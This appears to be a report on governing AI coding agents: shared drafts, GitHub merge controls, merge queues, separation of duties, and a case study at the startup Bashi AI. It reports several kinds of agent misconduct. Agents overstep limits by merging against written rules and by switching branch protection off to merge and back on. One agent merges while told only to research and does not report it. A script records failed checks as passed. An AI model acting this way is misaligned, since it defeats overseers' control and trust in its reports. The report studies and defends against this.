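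The assumptions about behavior are invented, and no field data exist to replace them, but they seem plausible. An agent with a sale to plan by Friday may well use a figure marked "not accepted" if it doesn't know who could settle the matter. If the label shows that the head of purchasing has to accept the price, the agent can ask, and a single reply settles it for all four. The formula doesn't apply to the last row, because there the second round of documents never happens. That outcome requires the pricing agent to mark its own sale proposal as resting on an unaccepted cost. Otherwise readers of the proposal won't see the warning, because they never open the note.

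The count goes back to 13 if the agents ignore the label or if somebody wrongly marks the note as accepted. In the second case, people also have less reason to doubt the note, as with the false claims labeled as register entries in Li and colleagues' experiment.

Finding the wrong documents can take longer than fixing them. Say the shop's staff and agents wrote 300 documents that week. Searching for "$12" would turn up the forecast but not the sale proposal, which mentions only $25. If each document links to the ones it depends on, somebody can follow the links to find the twelve that are wrong. Otherwise, they have to check all 300 to be sure of catching every one.

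### When visibility helps

Hiding drafts until someone accepts them would keep the employee who knows the supplier's prices from seeing the $12 and correcting it. Openness is one of the main reasons for having a shared workspace, and there is good evidence that it can work.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, November 2026) studied a scientist and a team of Claude agents running three experiments at an X-ray facility in New York. Specialized agents handled the instrument, the data analysis, the choice of the next measurement and the live charts, under a lead agent. The team kept every message between its members. The researchers used language models to trace who had introduced, caught and fixed each error that the team corrected, and had human annotators and other models check samples of the results.

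Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved two or more participants. In only 7% to 13%, one participant made, caught and fixed the error alone. The lead agent introduced the most errors (45% to 61%) and also caught the most. The scientist caught 18% of all errors in the first and third experiments and 8% in the second, not counting the scientist's own.

These figures look far better than the 1.4% of errors that team members repaired in the runs studied by Huang and colleagues, but the studies measured different things. The X-ray study starts from corrections, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed and can't be used to calculate what share of errors the team caught. If we likewise exclude unrepaired and trivial errors from Huang and colleagues' data, someone other than the agent at fault dealt with about 24% of the rest. That is still well below the X-ray team's figure, although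 "involving" two participants is a looser standard. The X-ray study also covered only one scientist, one facility and one agent system, and it used newer models with an expert watching throughout.

In the individual cases, the people and agents who caught errors had independent information to check a claim against; a second copy of the claim would not have helped. The scientist had asked for measurements as close as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent had confirmed that setting, but the points on the live chart still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The scientist knew what the chart should look like and noticed the error, and another agent then fixed the code. Agents also caught the scientist's mistakes. The lead agent pointed to files on the disk when the scientist said that no data had come in yet, and the analysis agent used a calibration measurement to show that a stated distance was wrong. These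 cases fit the memory experiments, where a wrong entry did much less harm when the right information was also available.

The reader also has to check the workspace after a correction is posted. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of agents shared a store. When the instructions included a sentence about rechecking it, 99 of 100 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked again after their partner had written something, and all 99 read the entry. Without that sentence, none of the 100 did, but in 71 of those cases the partner had never written anything, so the fairer figure is 0 out of 29. Of those 29 agents, 16 had already handed in their work and 13 carried on without looking. A correction to the kettle price may therefore reach nobody who has already read the $12 in the shared workspace, unless the system sends a notice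 or the agents are told to check again before they finish.

Finally, the reader needs to know whose decision it is. Barres and colleagues asked five models to read complete records of workdays and judge whether the agent had handled them well, without showing them the benchmark's checks. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. On the two runs with the unapproved advertising slot, the models gave a favorable verdict all 30 times, and 19 of their explanations described the offer with approval. One model wrote that "the slot is hers to schedule". The models could see the offer but didn't recognize that it needed the sales manager's approval. A status label naming who must approve the offer would at least have put that information next to it.

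A label may still not be enough if it is only text for agents to read. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of coding agents on a related problem, where one agent changes a shared interface while another keeps building on the old version. New teams without inherited rules produced software that behaved correctly in 25.4% of tests. The figure was 34.6% when teams could read an earlier team's working rules, and 41.2% when the system also enforced those rules, for example by assigning reviewers and checking for current test results. The study measured software quality, not the spread of drafts, but the same approach would suit the shop. Everyone could still read and correct the purchasing agent's note, but the system would refuse any price change that relied on a cost the head of purchasing hadn't accepted.

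## How merge controls admit a code change

A rule that exists only in agents' written instructions can hold for weeks and then fail. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes one such failure in Whelk, a software product with apps for phones and computers. Duncan Grazier is the only person on the project, and AI agents write most of the code. In the first 108 days, the repository gained 2,364 commits, of which 1,551 listed a model as co-author. The agents' instruction file said that an agent never merges, but on September 24 an agent merged a change. Four days later, Grazier enforced the rule with a server permission. The server now replies "permission_denied" when an agent tries to merge, and no agent had merged anything between that change and mid-November.

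A second rule, against writing comments in the code, remained only a written instruction in a file, and the agents added about 1,200 comments in seven weeks. Grazier thinks agents follow prose rules until they have a good local reason to make an exception, and that they can usually find one. This is one person's experience over a few months, and a single bad merge is little evidence of how often agents break such rules. But unlike the permission, the written rule depended on every agent choosing to follow it every time.

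Grazier also keeps agents from closing tasks, choosing what to work on next, answering their own questions and starting releases. The drawback is that all work waits for one reader, who limits each change to 1,500 handwritten lines. A team with several reviewers needs more detailed conditions than "only this person merges", and code-hosting platforms offer many of them.

### Opening the pull request

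In the online shop example, an agent fixes the discount bug by making the shared discount function return whole cents instead of dollars, so it returns 500 for a $5 discount. The agent also updates every page that uses the function.

An agent with write access can push this change to a branch and open a pull request itself, but the same access may let it do much more. A propose-only design withholds that access. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a GitHub tool for running agents as part of a repository's automation, works this way. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes the steps:

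1. The agent commits its work in its own copy of the code and writes a request for a pull request into a structured file.
2. The system exports the commits as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.
3. A separate job with its own permissions fetches the latest version of the target branch and applies the patch to a new branch.
4. The job pushes that branch and opens the pull request.

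If someone has changed the same lines in the meantime and the job can't combine the two versions, it starts the branch from the older commit. GitHub then shows the conflict, and a person resolves it.

The job enforces limits that the agent can't change. By default, it opens one pull request per run, always as a draft, with at most 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes of changes. It also refuses edits to files such as lists of outside software packages, the code-owner file, agents' instruction files and those in the repository's automation folder. This keeps an agent from rewriting its own rules, whether by accident or because someone hid instructions in text it read.

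The job checks the size and location of a change, but not whether it is correct. If the agent had put the decimal point in the wrong place, the fix would still have become a draft pull request.

### Letting the tests run

Most teams test pull requests with GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. GitHub treats Copilot's coding agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so a person must click to allow workflows to run on the agent's changes. This click doesn't affect whether the changes may merge.

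The wait protects any secrets that the workflows can reach, but it also delays test results until a person approves the run. In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets repository administrators drop this requirement, as announced in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. Approval is still required by default. Dropping it seems reasonable for a repository whose test workflow has no secrets and can only read the code. It is much riskier if the same workflow can publish the shop's website, because unreviewed code would then run with permission to publish.

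By default, pull requests from GitHub Agentic Workflows don't start any tests. To have tests start automatically, a team has to give the job an additional token.

### Required checks

Suppose the shop requires a check named "test" on main. GitHub looks for a result with that name on the pull request's latest commit. A missing or failed result blocks the merge, and a pass on an earlier commit doesn't count.

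A required check passes if its result is "success", "skipped" or "neutral", according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. Teams commonly split their tests into several parallel jobs and require only a final job that depends on them. If one of the test jobs fails, GitHub skips the final job, and the failure may not block the merge. To prevent this, the team has to configure the final job to run regardless of the earlier jobs' results. However, if GitHub skips a whole workflow, for example because the pull request touches none of the files it covers, the workflow's required checks stay pending and unintentionally block the merge.

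A required check also doesn't prove, by default, that any test ran. Any person or program with write permission can set the state of any check, so an agent with that permission could mark "test" as passed itself. An administrator can prevent this by naming the app that must report the result. Even then, the tests are usually files in the same repository, so an agent can weaken a test in the very pull request it is meant to test, and a reviewer has to notice the change.

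Scripts that merge pull requests sometimes read GitHub's summary of a commit, the "combined status", instead of the required check. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for commit statuses* defines the combined status as a success if the latest status from every reporting service is a success. But it covers only commit statuses, and GitHub also has a separate kind of result called checks. GitHub Actions produces checks, according to GitHub's *Status checks*, so the combined status omits its results. The table shows what follows if "test" runs in GitHub Actions and an outside service posts an optional license scan as a commit status.

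| Result of "test" | License scan | Rule requiring "test" | Combined status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Failed | Allows the merge | Failure |
| Failed | Passed | Blocks the merge | Success |
| Never ran | Passed | Blocks the merge | Success |
| Skipped by a condition | Passed | Allows the merge | Success |

In the second and third rows, a script that relies on the summary would merge untested or broken code unless a branch rule stopped it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that a merge script at the startup Bashi AI relied on the combined status while branch protection was off and merged four pull requests that lacked a passing required check.

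### Review and later commits

Next, the discount fix needs an approving review from an account other than its author's. GitHub can't detect how carefully anyone read the change, or whether a person or an agent was using the reviewer's account.

In GitHub's rulesets, the newer alternative to branch protection rules, a rule requiring a pull request doesn't by itself require anyone to approve it, according to *Available rules for rulesets*. An administrator has to set the number of approvals separately. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* says that a reviewer's "Request changes" doesn't block a merge unless the branch has a rule requiring pull requests. With that rule, the merge is blocked until the reviewer approves, but anyone with write permission can dismiss the review if the reviewer isn't available. A team can restrict who may dismiss reviews, and probably should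 if its agents have write permission.

Suppose a payments engineer approves the fix at 10:00, and at 10:05 the agent pushes another commit that also changes how the shop rounds sales tax. The engineer's approval is now a *stale approval*, because it was given to an earlier revision than the one that would be merged. If GitHub's optional protections are off, the approval still counts, and the tax change can enter main without review.

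GitHub offers two remedies. The stricter one dismisses stale approvals. GitHub records the changes that the reviewer approved and cancels the approval if they later differ, whether because of a new commit or because someone merged a related pull request into main. The milder one keeps old approvals but requires someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest version. If a team requires two approvals, only one reviewer then has to approve again. GitHub recommends the stricter option to teams worried that someone will slip unapproved content into an approved pull request. That concern applies to any agent that keeps committing after review.

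GitLab's defaults are stricter. It removes approvals when someone adds changes, unless a project turns this off, according to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*. It compares an identifier computed from the changed lines, so approvals can remain when the author only moves the same changes onto a newer version of main. A project can also choose to remove only the approvals of code owners whose files changed, so the other reviewers don't have to approve again.

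By default, GitLab doesn't let the author of a merge request approve it, but other people who have added commits to it can. A project can block them too, but if a colleague rebases the branch, which means replaying its commits on top of a newer version, Git records the colleague as the committer. The person who wrote the code may then be able to approve it. GitLab can also require approvers to enter a password or log in again before each approval, which would be hard for an agent with only an access token.

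### Code-owner approval

The payments team owns the discount function, so the shop's code-owner file assigns the pricing folder to that team. GitHub compares the paths of the changed files with the patterns in the code-owner file. If the shop requires code-owner approval, GitHub blocks the merge until an owner approves.

If several lines match a file, only the last one applies. If somebody later adds a line at the bottom that gives all Python files to the general developer team, the payments team no longer owns the Python code in the pricing folder, although its own line is still there. GitHub also skips lines with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist or lacks write access, so a misspelled team name can remove a control without blocking anything. GitHub highlights syntax errors when someone opens the file, but few people have a reason to open it. For a path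 with no owner, approval from anyone with write access is enough.

An agent can't avoid the payments team's review by deleting the team's line from the code-owner file in the pull request that changes the prices, because GitHub uses the target branch's version of the file. But it could first remove the line in what looks like a routine cleanup, then change the prices in a later pull request. GitHub therefore advises giving the code-owner file an owner as well.

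A code-owner file still can't require approval from both the Order and Payment owners for one file, but rulesets can. An administrator can name up to 15 teams, specify which files each must review, and require up to ten approvals from each. One approval from each of two teams would give the shop's order-status change the two independent acceptances it needs. As with code owners, only approvals from people with write permission count.

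### Who can skip the rules, and on which branches

Some accounts can merge without the required checks and approvals. By default, branch protection rules exempt administrators and anyone whose custom role includes permission to bypass them. Rulesets instead list who may bypass them, which can include roles, teams and apps. The list is easier to inspect, but it can also exempt an agent. An organization might add an app to the list so that it can update version numbers without review, and later let an agent use the same app for other work.

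Applying the rules to administrators is sensible, but administrators can still change the rules. They can turn off a requirement, merge a change, and turn the requirement back on. An agent with an administrator's credentials can do the same in seconds.

The rules also apply only to branches whose names match. If the shop protects main but publishes urgent repairs from a branch named "hotfix", a change can reach customers without meeting any of them. An administrator can protect several branches with a name pattern, but only one branch protection rule applies to a branch at a time, and GitHub says it can be hard to know which one if several match. Several rulesets can apply at once, and anyone who can read the repository can view them.

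Agents often split a large change into a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each builds on the branch of the one before. Only the bottom one targets main, so no rules may apply to merges further up the chain. Manji found that an agent at Bashi AI merged seven pull requests through unprotected branches in 58 seconds. The final merge into main still needed a fresh approval and a passing check. This is reasonable if the last reviewer examines the combined change, but a reviewer who assumes that colleagues have already approved the parts may only skim it.

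### Two changes that fail together

All the controls so far check one pull request at a time. While the discount fix waits for review, a second agent builds a gift-card page in a separate pull request. The page calls the discount function and relies on it returning dollars, as it does on main today. Let *M* be the current main, *A* the discount fix and *B* the gift-card page.

| Code under test | Gift-card page's handling of a $5 discount | Tests |
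|---|---|---|
| *M* + *A* | The page doesn't exist yet | Pass |
| *M* + *B* | Takes off $5 | Pass |
| *M* + *A* + *B* | Takes off $500 | Fail |

The two agents edited different files, so Git reports no conflict. If both pull requests passed their tests against *M* and both merge, main contains a combination of changes that nobody has tested.

GitHub's default, stricter setting for required checks prevents this by making every branch include the latest main before it merges. After *A* merges, the gift-card branch has to include *A* and rerun its tests, which then fail. The number of test runs grows quickly on a busy branch. If twenty pull requests are ready at once and every author updates after each merge, the tests run up to 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 times. The looser setting avoids the repeated runs but allows the $500 discount to merge.

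A *merge queue* automates the strict approach. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes the procedure, which runs as follows in the shop's case:

1. Someone adds *A* to the queue, and GitHub creates a temporary branch with *M* + *A* and starts the required checks.
2. Someone adds *B*. Without waiting for the first result, GitHub creates a second temporary branch with *M* + *A* + *B* and tests that too.
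3. The first branch passes and the second fails. GitHub merges *A* and removes *B* from the queue, with the reason shown on its page.

If *A* had failed instead, GitHub would have removed it, rebuilt the second branch as *M* + *B* and tested again. Neither agent made a mistake when it wrote its code, and the order of arrival determines which one has to do the repair. If the gift-card page had entered first, GitHub would have merged it and sent the discount fix back, and the first agent would have had to update one more page.

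### From Uber's queue to current ones

*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019), the best-known early account of this problem at scale, describes Uber's SubmitQueue. ("Master" was the usual name for the main branch, and "green" means every build and test passes.) Shortly before Uber launched a new version of its app for riders, engineers merged hundreds of individually tested changes within minutes. Together, the changes made the app much slower, and engineers spent hours searching for the ones responsible.

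In Uber's data, two pending changes that touched the same logical part of the code had a 5% chance of a real conflict, meaning that each worked alone but they failed together. With sixteen such changes, the chance was 40%.

Merge queues already existed. The Rust programming language project tested and merged one change at a time, which is safe but slow. At a thousand changes a day and 30 minutes of testing each, the last change would wait more than 20 days. Google's Chromium browser project tested changes in batches, but one bad change could make a whole batch fail. Zuul, a third queue system, tested changes in parallel on the assumption that every change ahead of them would pass, so each time one failed, it had to restart the tests for the changes behind it.

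SubmitQueue also prepares for failure. With two changes in the queue, three combinations might matter: *M* + *A*, *M* + *A* + *B*, and *M* + *B* in case *A* fails. For *n* changes that all affect one another, the number of combinations is

$$2^n - 1$$

which is already 1,023 for ten changes. Uber therefore estimates how likely each result is to be needed. If *A* has a 90% chance of passing, the system will need the result for *M* + *A* + *B* with 90% probability and the one for *M* + *B* with 10%, so it runs the first combination first. It also works out which changes can't affect each other and tests those separately.

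Uber still uses the system, which handles tens of thousands of changes a month from more than four thousand engineers, according to *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025). A small change can now overtake a large one if its tests give the same result with and without the large one. The gift-card page couldn't overtake the discount fix, because its tests pass without the fix and fail with it. Letting small changes overtake, along with better predictions of how long tests take, reduced the computing resources for testing by about 53% and the 95th-percentile wait by 37%.

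Most other companies use simpler products, such as GitHub's merge queue or GitLab's merge trains. Both test several pull requests in parallel, but test each one only on the assumption that those ahead of it will pass. Juloori and colleagues at Uber criticize them for restarting tests after a failure even when the failed change is unrelated to those behind it. *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (2025) adds that both test a fixed number of changes at once, while Zuul adjusts the number based on how often changes have been passing. These differences matter more as agents open more pull requests, because a failure near the front of a longer queue wastes more work.

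According to GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue*, merge queues are available for organizations' public repositories, but for their private repositories only on the Enterprise Cloud plan. A team with private code on a cheaper plan would have to rely on the stricter check setting or on another product.

### What a queue can miss

A queue catches the $500 discount only if some test covers discounts on the gift-card page. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents a whole queue of interacting pull requests to manage, addresses this weakness. Merging changes one at a time whenever they pass the public tests can keep all those tests passing and still admit a combination that fails hidden safety checks. This policy can also reject changes that are valid only together. If one agent changes the order-status database and another changes the app to match, each pull request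 may fail alone and never qualify for the queue unless someone who understands the connection combines them.

An administrator can relax the merge queue so that a group of pull requests merges even if some of them failed their tests, as long as the last one, which includes all the others, passed. This keeps unreliable tests from holding up the queue. However, if a real fault makes a test fail only occasionally, the fault can be merged when that test happens to pass on the last pull request.

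The merge queue can also have bugs. On April 23, 2026, a faulty update to GitHub's merge queue caused some merges to undo changes that teams had merged earlier. It affected groups of two or more pull requests merged with the "squash" method, which condenses each pull request into a single commit. According to GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), the fault lasted from 16:05 to 20:43 UTC and affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. Git still stored all the commits, but the main branches were wrong, and GitHub couldn't safely repair all of them automatically.

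Approvals and passing checks did not prevent this error because it arose when the queue wrote the final commit. Only a test or comparison run on main after the merge could have revealed that an earlier fix was missing.

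## Separation of duties when agents use people's accounts

Merge rules that require someone else's approval apply *separation of duties* to code. Under this much older principle, no single party may both make a change and approve it. Banks often call it maker and checker. One employee enters a payment, and a different one has to release it.

The rule comes from accounting, where its main purpose is to prevent fraud. According to *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide* from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, no employee or group of employees should be able to both commit and conceal errors or fraud in the normal course of work. The guide lists four duties to keep apart: holding assets, authorizing transactions, recording them and verifying them. An employee of the online shop who could both approve and pay suppliers' invoices could invent a supplier and send it money. If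 one person approves invoices and another pays them, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. The second person may also catch honest mistakes, such as an extra zero.

The rule can apply to each transaction instead of to each job. A clerk may prepare payment vouchers on Monday and issue checks on Tuesday, as long as none of the checks are for vouchers that clerk prepared. Similarly, two programmers can review each other's code changes but not their own. To enforce this, a system has to record who made each change and identify who is trying to approve it.

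In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney built separation of duties into a model of computer security. Most security research then dealt with military secrets, but they argued that businesses worry more about fraud and errors in their data. In their model, users can change important data only through approved programs, and different people carry out the steps of a sensitive operation. For a purchase, one person authorizes the order, others record the arrival of the goods and of the invoice, and another authorizes the payment. Computer security researchers held a workshop in response to the paper in October 1987, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

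Two details of the model matter for coding agents. The system must authenticate every user who runs an approved program, because it can't separate people's duties without identifying them. Anyone who certifies a program, and so controls the list of people allowed to use it, may not run that program.

### What SOC 2 and SLSA require

Many software companies encounter the rule in a SOC 2 examination, in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for these examinations. Business customers often want to see the resulting report before they share sensitive data. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls, and a type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period.

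Under criterion CC8.1 of AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), a company must, among other things, authorize, test, approve and implement changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures in a way that meets its objectives. The criterion doesn't specify how many people must take part. It comes with "points of focus", such as having a process for approving changes before implementation and another for emergencies, but a company doesn't have to address every one.

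The AICPA revised the SOC 2 points of focus in 2022. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the audit firm Wolf & Company, says the revision stresses segregation of duties, so that nobody can approve or test their own work. *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, from the accounting firm Baker Tilly, describes the change more modestly as clarified guidance.

Even so, CC8.1 does not prescribe two-person code review. Sensiba's *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, from a third audit firm, lists four common methods:

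- enforced peer review of code changes
- enforced approval of each release before deployment
- complete separation of developers from the people who can release software
- automatic alerts about code changes and deployments

A company chooses its own controls and describes them to its auditor, who tests whether they worked. If the company says that a second person approves every merge, it has to show that this happened.

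SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for showing how a piece of software was made, is much more specific. At the highest of the four levels in its *Source* requirements, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. A trusted person is a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. The review must cover the final revision and counts only for the branch it was meant for.

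SLSA also defines a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates outside software packages, which an organization may exempt from review. No one person may have the power to influence the robot's identity or code unilaterally. A coding agent that follows one programmer's instructions would probably struggle to qualify. If the agent isn't a trusted robot and can't be a trusted person, its changes need two human reviewers, unless the organization counts the programmer who ran the agent as the uploader. That reading is reasonable if the programmer has read the change, but much harder to defend if the programmer only gave the agent a one-sentence instruction.

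### One account, one person

These rules apply to people, but platforms enforce them by comparing accounts. GitHub records an approval as an account, a revision, a state such as "approved", and a time. If the approving account isn't the author's, the gate counts the change as approved by a second person.

This worked fairly well while employees used their own accounts, though they occasionally shared passwords. But an agent running on a programmer's computer can often use the programmer's login. One agent can write the discount fix through the payments engineer's account, and another can review and approve it through the team lead's. GitHub then shows a change by one person and an approval by another, even if neither of them has looked at the code.

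Manji measured how often such approvals occurred at Bashi AI, a London startup whose product analyzes borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Prospective customers had asked how the company protected those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. It had decided to show that it controlled changes by offering GitHub approvals from someone other than the author.

The engineering team had a technical lead, Manji, and two software engineers. They all used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Manji ran many agent sessions in parallel, each with its own written brief. One session coordinated the work and ran the merges, another reviewed pull requests and relayed approvals, and others wrote code. No agent had its own account. Manji's sessions used Manji's GitHub account, the "lead account", which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the branch protection. The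 engineers' sessions used the engineers' accounts.

The study covers all 786 pull requests merged from July 21 to October 16, 2026. Manji compared GitHub's records with the saved transcripts of about 2,240 agent sessions. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the transcripts only went back to September 14. Manji searched them for commands that approved or merged something, and matched each command to the event that followed on GitHub. The event had to come within ten minutes of a direct command, or within four hours if a script was waiting for tests. A hand check of 30 matches found one error, in which a different agent command had carried out the merge. A match shows that a session issued a command, but not who decided that it should.

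Of the 786 pull requests, 229 carried explicit markers of agent involvement, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. Manji attributed another 428 to agents because they came from the lead account. The transcripts covered 342 of those and showed a session opening 330. In total, Manji associated 657 pull requests (84%) with agents. The real number may be higher, because the engineers also used agents and didn't always mark the work.

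### Testing a single merge

Manji didn't take GitHub's enforcement on trust, but recalculated from the records whether each merge had met the two main conditions. The test works as follows:

1. Take the head revision at the time of the merge.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that revision, submitted before the merge from an account other than the author's. It must be that reviewer's latest review, and it doesn't count if the approval was later dismissed.
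3. Find all runs of the required check on the same revision that started before the merge, and take the one that started last.
4. The merge passes if step 2 found an approval, and the run from step 3 succeeded and finished before the merge.

Suppose an agent pushes the last commit of the discount fix at 10:05. The tests run from 10:06 to 10:14 and pass, the payments engineer approves at 10:20, and the merge follows at 10:21. This merge passes. If the engineer's only approval had come at 10:00, it would be for an earlier revision and the merge would fail. The merge would also fail if somebody approved at 10:10 and merged at 10:12, because the tests were still running, even though they passed at 10:14.

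GitHub normally returns only the latest run of each check, which could hide an earlier failure behind a successful rerun, so Manji's script requests every run. The analysis needed about a thousand read-only requests, few enough for a team to repeat it regularly. Every merge should pass on a branch whose protection is working. The test is useful because it also finds merges made while the protection was off or on branches it didn't cover.

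Bashi AI tightened its rules during the study, so the study is divided into three periods. The table excludes 63 pull requests from a bot that updates third-party software packages.

| Period | Merges | Approval of the merged revision | Passing check on the merged revision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to September 27: administrators could merge without approval | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
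| Transition, September 28 to October 2: the rule covered administrators, with suspensions | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from October 3: the rule stayed on | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98%) |

Of the 391 merges in the setup period, 264 had no approval from another account, and 22 more had approval only for an earlier revision. Few merges failed because of tests. In the enforced period, all six failures were merges into working branches that the company's rule didn't cover. All 263 merges into main passed.

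### The 71 approvals

Going by its GitHub records alone, the company had nearly perfect two-person control from October 3. The transcripts make it possible to check whether a person or an agent was using each account in those 263 merges.

| Only valid approval came from | Pull request came from | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | The lead account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
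| The lead account, submitted by an agent session | An engineer's account, with agent markers | 57 |
| The lead account, submitted by an agent session | An engineer's account, without markers | 14 |

For 71 merges, or 27%, an agent session had submitted the required approval through Manji's account. This was the normal procedure. Over the last two periods, the lead account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and a session submitted every approval. Of the 88 approval commands in the transcripts, 57 used a script that approved a change only if all the tests on its latest revision had passed. The required check already covered much of that, so the approval added little unless the session's review, or Manji's, had found something.

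Manji had made some of the decisions personally and used a session to pass them on, and had left others to sessions with instructions to review critically. Nobody recorded which was which, and the approvals look identical on GitHub, so nobody can now identify who decided each of the 71. The number of merges that no person decided to accept could be anywhere from none to all 71.

The other 192 merges aren't a human-only group either. Without transcripts from the engineers' computers, Manji couldn't check who submitted their approvals, and one of the two engineers reported using review agents.

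Whether the 71 merges defeated the purpose of the rule depends on which purpose is meant. An engineer wrote each change, either alone or by directing an agent, and Manji directed the agent that approved it. A dishonest engineer would still have had to get a harmful change past a session that somebody else controlled. That is some protection against fraud, though less if the change contained hidden instructions that misled the reviewing agent. The protection against mistakes is harder to judge, because all the sessions ran the same product and might overlook the same things. The 71 approvals are not enough to show that two people agreed to each change, which SLSA requires at its highest level.

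Agents had also taken over most of the merging. The lead account made 317 of the 332 merges in the last two periods. Agent sessions issued the merge command or ran a merge script for 262 of those 317, and set GitHub to merge automatically for another 24. One-off agent scripts made 24 more, and Manji found no command for the remaining seven.

### How changes got past the rule

Agents could suspend the rule they were working under. On September 25, one session extended the approval requirement to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests with its subagents, and then restored it. On September 29, a script removed the requirement, merged one change and put the requirement back ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during an emergency security repair, scripts did much the same for individual merges.

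Every protection change in the transcripts came from an agent session, although the transcripts wouldn't include any changes a person made on GitHub's website. The lead account could both control the rule and act under it, a combination that Clark and Wilson's model rules out. Manji notes that such an account would be a weakness even without agents, which only made it quick and routine to use.

In the transition period, 17 merges into main or production broke the company's own rule. Thirteen received approval afterwards and four never did. CC8.1 allows emergency changes, so Manji expects an auditor to treat late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from no approval. SLSA is stricter about claims of continuous enforcement. If a change enters a branch while a control is off, the organization must restart its claim from a later revision. By that standard, Bashi AI could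 claim continuous enforcement of its approval rule on main only from some point after the rule's last suspension.

The merge script that relied on GitHub's combined status merged four pull requests on October 1, during the same emergency, after somebody reran a failed job. Three had failed the required check, and the fourth had no run that started before its merge. The script recorded all four in the company's change log as having passed. The changes may have been harmless, because the failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main, but anyone relying on the log would have believed that the tests had passed. The team changed the script to read the required check's result directly.

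The seven merges in 58 seconds came from a stack of eight pull requests that redesigned part of the product's interface. On October 14, one engineer approved all eight within about ten minutes and wrote a review of 459 to 870 characters on each. An agent then merged the upper seven from the top down, each into the branch below it. Each merge changed the content of the next pull request, so six of the seven were merged with stale approvals. Their tests started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

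None of this broke the company's rule, which covered only main and production. The engineer approved the combined change of 1,325 lines in 56 files before it entered main. But GitHub attributes all seven earlier merges to the technical lead, who ran none of them by hand. It's also impossible to tell from the records whether the engineer read the combined change as carefully as the eight separate reviews would suggest.

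Branch protection worked where it applied. In the last two periods, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests because the content had changed after review. All but one of the 84 received a new approval before merging, and the exception was a production release during the emergency.

Written instructions worked less well. In August, an agent told only to research and report back merged two pull requests and replaced another with a new one. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report. Between September 21 and October 8, the team wrote 45 standing rules to correct agents' behavior. Technical controls fully enforced only three and partly enforced seven. The other 35 existed only as text that an agent in a later session might not read.

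Manji concludes that agents did not create new kinds of control failure, and this seems right. People shared credentials, ignored rules that existed only on paper and wrote faulty scripts long before they had agents. But at Bashi AI, agents ran routines many times a day under the name of a person who may not have been watching.

### What the engineers said they reviewed

Two days after the study period ended, Manji asked the two engineers three rating questions and two open ones. Each answered without seeing the other's replies.

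| Statement about agent-built pull requests | Engineer 1 | Engineer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| I read and understand every changed line | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Reviewing them takes the same effort as reviewing a colleague's work | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| I know whether the account's owner or an agent prepared the change | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Engineer 1 usually read much of a change, "but not every line". Review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer read their findings and the exact text of the review before deciding whether to post it. The engineer also decided whether to block a change and what needed a follow-up, while agents checked that earlier suggestions had gone in and that nothing in the change had been altered since its last approval. Reviewing had become less about reading code and more about making these decisions.

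Engineer 2 checked the tests that agents had written and looked for needlessly complicated code. Both engineers said their reviews had mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code. Engineer 2 mentioned boundary values, the extreme inputs where programs often fail. Engineer 1 had found a test that passed "green by luck" in the automated run but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. The agent-built change was fixed before it was merged. Reviews that only repeated what the automated tests had shown added little, and reapproving a change that had not been modified took almost no effort.

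Engineer 1 also described two approvals that came "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that the product would otherwise have accepted as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it counted both as ordinary approvals, and the lead account merged both changes without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request with the fix for one of them. A request for changes instead would have blocked both merges unless somebody dismissed it.

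An approval in these reviews therefore meant that a person had checked an agent's findings and decided to accept the change. No one can show this for the 71 approvals from the lead account. But a person who checks only the agent's findings may miss problems that the agent overlooked.

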